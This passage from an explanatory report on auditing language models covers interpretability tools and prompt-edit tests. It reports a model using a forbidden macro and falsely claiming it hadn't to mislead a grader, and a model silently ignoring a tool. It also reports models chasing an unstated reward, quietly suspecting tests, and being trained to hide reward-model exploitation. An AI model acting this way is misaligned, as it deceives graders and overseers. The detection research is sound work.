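The substitute doesn't fully reproduce the original's activations, and the graph includes the remainder as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining it. Like any surrogate, it could match the original's outputs and still work differently inside. But the original model produced "Sacramento", so the result shows that a direction learned from the substitute affects the original's answer as its label suggests. The graph may still omit important routes to "Austin".

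The way the researchers hold earlier layers fixed also guarantees that some of the internal effects they measure will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

An auditor could use the same check on the lender's language model by finding features that are active on the refused postcode, suppressing them, and seeing whether refusals turn into approvals. If they do, the auditor has strong evidence that the postcode mattered. If nothing changes, the model might still be using the postcode through the part of its activations that the features don't capture.

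### Turning an activation into sentences

Interpreting features and graphs takes trained researchers a lot of time. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that explains activations in ordinary English instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the target, the model researchers want to understand.

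- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages describing that activation.
- The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, training tries to minimise the average reconstruction error:

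$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

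The verbalizer writes nonsense if it starts as a plain copy of the target, because that copy has never been trained on activations in place of words. The researchers therefore give it and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

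The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes those that led to a better reconstruction more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The paper's NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

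The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for every activation, so it is impractical to read the whole of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors can avoid much of this computation by reading selectively. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, read only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation. On three of four datasets, this found a relevant description almost as often as reading every position.

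### What Anthropic found with it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in safety audits of Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language.

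In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and then ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the reported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive.

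NLAs also allow interventions. The researchers edit a description, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and take the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. They then add it to the target's activation with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

One test used a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". The descriptions of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Changing the rabbit to a mouse in those descriptions, along with related words, could make the second line end in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

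In a second experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the couplet experiment because the edit doesn't specify the new answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

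In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line declaring that it hadn't. According to the NLA descriptions, this line was a trick to mislead the grader. The experiment with odd numbers makes it more believable that NLAs can pick up unspoken reasoning about rewards, but it doesn't confirm their account of the macro case.

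### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to an evaluation.

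By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

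Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly in three ways. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the opposite way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within noise.

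These results suggest that the measure responds to something relevant, but its absolute level tells us little. A transcript counts as showing awareness if even one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so reading more descriptions would raise the figure. On a test that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail, the measure even detected less awareness than was evident from the model's own words.

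Šekrst and Geld point out that all three checks would give the same results if the activations recorded only that the prompt looked artificial or resembled a benchmark. The checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

The paper also reports an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had trained it to exploit known errors in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

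That is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The researchers chose which layer to read because earlier work had found the relevant information there. An NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the reward model. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" One common training method uses activations from conversations in which an instruction determines the right answer. Asking a specific question is more convenient than hoping that a general description will mention the point of interest, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that slightly rewording a question could shift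 the scores by ten percentage points, and that the oracles confidently invented explanations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle received activations from just before a model chose between answers A and B. The oracle could barely predict the choice, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

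The central objection to NLAs is that a description can help the reconstructor find the right activation without being correct about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld develop this objection in detail, separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that describes its role.

Imagine three descriptions of an activation in the lender's language model, at the point where it has just read an applicant's address.

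| Description | Correct about the activation's role? |
|---|---|
| "The applicant lives in the refused postcode." | Doesn't mention it |
| "The applicant lives in the refused postcode, which is a reason to refuse her." | Yes |
| "The applicant lives in the refused postcode, and the model is checking that the address is complete." | No |

If the postcode is all the reconstructor needs, the three descriptions get the same score. In practice, the extra words may shift the reconstruction a little, but the score depends on whether they move it closer to the activation, not on whether they are true. Suppressing the postcode features and checking whether the decision changes would distinguish the second description from the third.

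Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the score favours true claims. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text the model was reading, not its reasoning. False claims that were close to the subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training, although a score that penalised them should have made them rarer.

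They interpret the experiment with odd numbers similarly. Changing "reward" to "penalty" affected the model's choice, so the activation matters to that choice. But the activation might represent a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce even numbers, and the edit could have the same effect in all three cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree with much of this. They acknowledge that the verbalizer is a black box and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They advise auditors to look for themes that recur at several points in a text, treat them as hypotheses, and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but think it fails where it matters most, because there may be no other way to confirm that a model is deceiving its developers or suspects it is being tested.

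Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think the verbalizer has an advantage over asking the model whether it suspects a test. They argue that a deceptive model could lie, whereas training rewards the verbalizer for capturing everything in the activation. Šekrst and Geld answer that even a complete record of an activation doesn't necessarily show what the activation does.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the reconstruction score. The descriptions can still be useful, because knowing what an activation contains can be a valuable lead, as it was with the Russian replies. But even if an activation contains her postcode, an auditor needs another experiment to show that the model refused her because of it.

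Šekrst and Geld would make that experiment part of the method. Auditors would report identifying and characterising claims separately, publish the error rate on the claims they can check, and edit a sample of the characterising claims. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, the auditor can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

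### How much of a description the score depends on

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested descriptions one claim at a time. He used a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each claim $c$ in a description $z$, he replaced that claim with a false alternative and measured the fall in the reconstruction score $r$:

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet changing a specific claim noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

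The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that matter. In one control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation. If so, no verbalizer could have reported them reliably.

Dingeto found a different failure in a small artificial setting, where he generated texts from templates so he knew which facts were true. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored these false statements but still relied on true ones.

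Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and found little sign of any. But their test might miss a code that relies on false statements, because a false statement remains false when paraphrased or translated. Training a second reconstructor is a better check, although Dingeto's result comes from a toy setting and may not hold for large models.

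The warm start also affects how truthful the descriptions are. In another 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one NLA on ordinary summaries from Claude and another on summaries they had told Claude to make false.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims true of the text, after the warm start | Claims true of the text, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
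| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one produced about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Joint training made true claims less common for the ordinary NLA. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed to rebuild the activations.

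Training did remove material that was merely irrelevant. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than the two small NLAs. Of its claims, 64% of those about a text's theme were true, 28% of those about names, and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, so an auditor can't use FVE to decide which NLA to believe.

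In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar divergence during training with Qwen3-8B, a newer small model. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. Scores on all their usefulness tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information that helps auditors in favour of information that helps the reconstructor.

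### Whether the information was in the prompt anyway

If a verbalizer reports only what the prompt already contains, an auditor could read the prompt instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1-8B, the better verbalizer answered 64% of the questions correctly, as did the same language model when given the prompt and no activations.

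They then trained a target model on facts about invented people and their tastes, which the verbalizers had never seen. The target learned the facts, but neither verbalizer recovered any of them. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer knew the facts. It often gave the correct answers, which it can't have read from the target. An auditor of the lender's model faces the same risk, because a verbalizer that has learned from ordinary text that banks care about debt might mention debt even if the lender's model ignores it.

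There is good evidence that NLAs can do better than these verbalizers. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it. They then applied NLAs trained on the original models to these copies, without retraining the NLAs. On identical text that contained none of the three words, the NLAs' descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

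This rebuts the claim that NLAs merely repeat the prompt, at least for a common word that a model has been trained to keep hinting at. It doesn't resolve the objection about identification, because naming the word doesn't explain how the model uses it.

Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs can also reveal things a model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this.

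### Making chosen facts easier to verify

Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims can make its descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing added a language model that judged checkable claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate when used for the last 50 steps of training, but made the descriptions vague when used throughout. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it doesn't test what the descriptions imply about the model's reasoning.

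Dingeto changes the target model instead. During its training, he adds simple linear predictors that must recover chosen facts $y$ from an activation $h(\theta)$:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\,y\big).$$

The first term is the model's ordinary training loss, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the model and the predictors, and $w$ is the weight of the second term. This decodability supervision trains the model to keep the chosen facts easy to decode from its activations. An auditor can then train a new linear predictor, called a probe, and use it to check the verbalizer's claims about those facts.

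In the artificial setting, new verbalizers reported the chosen facts almost perfectly and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer named were in the text, up from 6% without the extra training. The probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. It also kept working when Dingeto put false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

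The lender would have to build this into its model, since it can't be added to a finished one, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the lender maintains it. The method also covers only facts chosen in advance. An auditor could ask for postcode to be one of them, and the probe would then show whether an activation contains the postcode, but not whether the decision depends on it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

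Bazzani and Mossing tested directly whether NLA descriptions reveal when a hint caused a model's wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked, so that the marks acted as a misleading hint. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge tried to tell from the NLA description alone whether the hint was the cause. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 steps made the judge better at this. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, and cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs and similar tools didn't help predict the effects of editing prompts.

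## Explaining a language model by editing its prompts

If an auditor can't tell from a model's activations whether a postcode caused a refusal, they can change the postcode and see whether the model still refuses. More generally, the auditor proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove it, samples many answers, and measures how much they change. This method needs only black-box access and works for any cause that someone can edit out of the prompt.

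The auditor needs many answers to each prompt because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the lender's language model refuses an application in 27 of 30 runs, but in only 3 of 30 after the auditor replaces the postcode. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain a gap that large. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because chance can easily produce them. If a model refuses half the time whatever the postcode, two sets of 30 answers will differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time.

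### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentioned

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used prompt edits to check models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender.

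Their full method has a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages. GPT-4o then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version. Let $P(y)$ be the share of answers $y$ to the original question, and $P_{c'}(y)$ the share after the concept $C$ takes a new value $c'$ from a set $V$. The effect of the concept is

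$$\text{effect}(C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}\ \sum_y P_{c'}(y)\,\log\frac{P_{c'}(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the edit changes nothing. With natural logarithms, an edit that cuts refusals from 90% to 10% has an effect of 1.76, and one that cuts them from 90% to 80% has an effect of 0.04. Since 50 answers give a noisy estimate, a statistical model pools the results of edits to similar concepts.

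GPT-4o also reads the explanations and judges how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' measured effects.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven. The models had to say who was generally incompetent.

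| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: explanations implying it mattered | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: explanations implying it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth from the prompt, both models often chose the man asking for help. The actions were still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the cautious answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid such judgements about social groups.

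GPT-4o's explanations score −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5's score 0.72, although GPT-3.5's almost never mention wealth either. The score is a correlation over three concepts, so it can be high even when the explanations omit a concept that mattered. An auditor therefore learns more from the table than from the score.

Across 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models, which are now old.

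### What single edits miss

Mayne and colleagues object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts combine. The applicant described earlier needs an adequate income and either a job or a guarantor, and has all three. She is still approved if either her job or her guarantor is removed. Each would therefore have a measured effect of zero, and an explanation that correctly named them would get a poor score. Single edits do better when two causes work only together, because removing either one then changes the answer.

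Changing one concept can also produce a case that makes no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own data, it turned an entry-level employee into an executive who still earned less than $3,000 a month, and it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

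Some errors come from the model that writes the edits. Matton and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4o removed a patient's gender but left "he" in the text. In another, an edit meant to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman also swapped their sexes, so any change in the answer could have come from either swap.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical questions, avoids this problem by deleting the relevant text and checking only whether the answer changes. This method is simpler and its results are easier to interpret, but deletion can leave gaps in the text, and checking only for a changed answer would often miss edits that make the answer less likely without changing it.

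A more basic question is what else should change when one concept is edited. *LIBERTy* (2026) tests explanations against texts from a known causal process, which shows what else would have changed if one concept had been different. Explanations based on edits by language models do badly on this test because the edits follow the editing model's assumptions, not the process that produced the text. If an auditor of the lender changes only the postcode, she tests whether the lender's model uses the postcode itself. To learn how the model would have treated the applicant if he had lived elsewhere, she also has to change his bank branch and whatever else would have been different.

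### Investigating surprising answers with CHIVE

Matton and colleagues test a fixed list of concepts. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, instead looks for surprising behaviour and chooses experiments to explain it. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
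2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer. This question stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. **Investigate.** Claude runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Claude then writes an explanation.
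4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and low-scoring investigations are dropped.

An investigation costs about one to two dollars in calls to Claude, not counting the cost of running the target. The screening step took the most manual work, because early versions kept flagging uninteresting behaviour.

In the main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, with the parameters max and min. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

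Claude's other experiments narrowed down the cause.

| Prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
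| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Names that suggest the limits of a range cause the mistake, and the rest of the script doesn't matter. Neither "max" nor "min" has much effect without the other. These results are good evidence about which part of the prompt causes the mistake, but they don't show how the names lead the network to make it.

Claude's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. Claude marked as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug in order to seem helpful. But whatever the reason, asking Gemma to look for bugs cut how often it made the mistake from 87% to 43%. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the explanations as ground truth, and they base their evaluations only on the measured results.

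CHIVE can also expose a false reason in a model's written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Can activation tools predict the result of an edit?

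Karvonen and colleagues first used these experiments to test tools that read a model's activations. They turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out results in between, such as the 44-point change for the request to look for bugs, because sampling noise could put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold.

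A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the target's conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with the conversation alone, and also with up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives their AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance.

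| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and more tool calls or longer readings didn't change it. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles and his three co-authors had helped develop NLAs, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

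The tools changed the predictions but did not improve them overall. With the NLA, Opus became less accurate on true claims (from 73% to 63%) and more accurate on false ones (from 74% to 81%), because it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims examined.

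In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would make a difference.

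### What the null result means for an audit

An auditor who can query the model doesn't need to predict the result of an edit, because testing the edit takes a few dozen queries and gives a better answer. The null result therefore matters mainly for questions that no clean edit can settle. Whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test is one such question, because making a prompt look less like a test usually changes other things too.

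Karvonen and colleagues admit their test is only a stand-in for such cases. They mostly studied simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing, which the tools could pick up. Auditors also use the tools to ask what a model knew or believed, which is a different question from what caused its behaviour.

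The two questions are hard to separate, however. An auditor who reads from a model's activations that it thought it had permission to bypass a safeguard will probably be reassured, but only by assuming that the model would otherwise have left the safeguard alone, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that these tools alone provide only suggestive evidence for such claims. This seems right, since the tools didn't help in cases where the researchers could check the answer.

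The result doesn't contradict the tools' earlier successes in auditing games. Narrow training that gives a model a secret often leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt, such as a hidden word. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often a detail of the prompt itself, so it doesn't stand out. The test also let the tools only read activations, so it isn't evidence against experiments that change them, like the one that replaced Texas with California.

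Another defence of the tools is that they suggest causes nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published NLA cases, including the Russian reply to an English prompt. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, auditors should probably ask a language model for possible causes before seeking access to activations.

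### Training models on the experiments

CHIVE's second use was to train models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. A model saw one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit's effect, and learned to judge whether the claim was true. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 claims from investigations it ran on itself, so its training didn't depend on a stronger model.

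Training on planted hints had mostly failed to carry over to other kinds of question. To see whether the new training would carry over better, the researchers tested the models on planted hints, which the new training had not targeted. Some hints were a user's opinion on a moral question, and others were cues in exam questions. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer.

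| Model and type of hint | Before training: hint mattered | Before training: hint didn't matter | After training: hint mattered | After training: hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% | 100% | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% | 99% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% | 1% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost every time, so its answers were useless. After training, it usually correctly identified when a user's opinion had influenced its answer. The large model improved too, but still failed to report most of the hints that had influenced its answers. Both models also got better at predicting the effects of edits in new CHIVE investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations. On these investigations, they did about as well as Claude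 Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Li and colleagues, who used planted hints with the same two models, had found an advantage for self-prediction, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

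Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use to an auditor who could run the edit. A model would be more useful if it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test, so the researchers also trained both models to write full explanations, listing causes and the experiments that supported them. The large model's accuracy in reporting when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model's didn't improve. In new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they confidently described experiments whose stated results were often wrong.

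### Keeping only the claims that survive a test

If an explanation predicts the result of an experiment, people can check it before relying on it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called FAX that includes this check. In FAX, a language model explains a different model, either a game-playing program or a classifier of tabular data.

The language model first drafts an explanation with the help of tools such as SHAP. FAX splits the draft into claims and looks for those without reliable support. It tests each of these with up to three calls to tools that change the input and run the explained model on the changed version. For example, one claim might be that a program playing the survival game Crafter made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, FAX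 removes or rewrites the claim. It keeps claims that pass, and if the tests are inconclusive, it omits the claim or marks it as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on 41 questions about three Crafter programs with different goals. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the program would do in altered scenes, and the researchers ran the program to see which were right.

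| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness, as rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 46% | 0.90 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% | 0.29 |
| Draft revised without tests | 18% | 0.84 |
| Draft left as it was | 17% | 0.90 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, so the improvement came from running the program. The unchecked drafts still got the same informativeness rating as FAX's explanations.

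Each explanation led to its own set of predictions, and some sets may have been easier than others, so the 46% is not the share of true statements in FAX's explanations. The scoring also favors FAX, because both rely on changing the scene and running the program. No other method in the comparison had the same number of extra runs to use freely, which might account for part of FAX's lead. FAX used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for the unchecked version.

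FAX showed no clear advantage on three familiar tabular datasets, including German Credit. Its explanations led to correct predictions 70% of the time, while a language model with no access to the classifier scored 74% by relying on general knowledge. To make general knowledge less useful, the researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 71% on this test, and the language model without access fell to 60% or 68% (both figures appear in the paper).

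Kim and colleagues didn't test FAX on explanations of language models, but the same check should work wherever an auditor can edit the prompt and sample new answers. Like single edits, the check could reject a true claim about the applicant's job because her guarantor alone was enough for approval. It would also test only the claims in the draft. If the draft attributes a refusal to debt and never mentions the postcode, the auditor has to add the postcode to the list of claims to test.

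## Running an audit and judging what it shows

Testing claims one at a time, as FAX does, makes an explanation more reliable, but an audit has to end in a verdict on the model, such as whether a regulator should let the lender keep using its classifier. An auditor can get from explanations to a verdict in eight steps. It helps to know in advance what failure would look like at each step, because a flawed audit can still produce a tidy report.

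### Stating the defect and agreeing on access

The first step is to write down what would count as a defect. In an audit of a lender's classifier, "The classifier is unfair" is too vague, because no result could disprove it. "Changing only the postcode turns at least 1% of approvals into refusals" is better, because two auditors who ran the same queries would reach the same answer. Auditors who don't know what to expect should list the kinds of defect they will look for, so that "none found" has a definite meaning.

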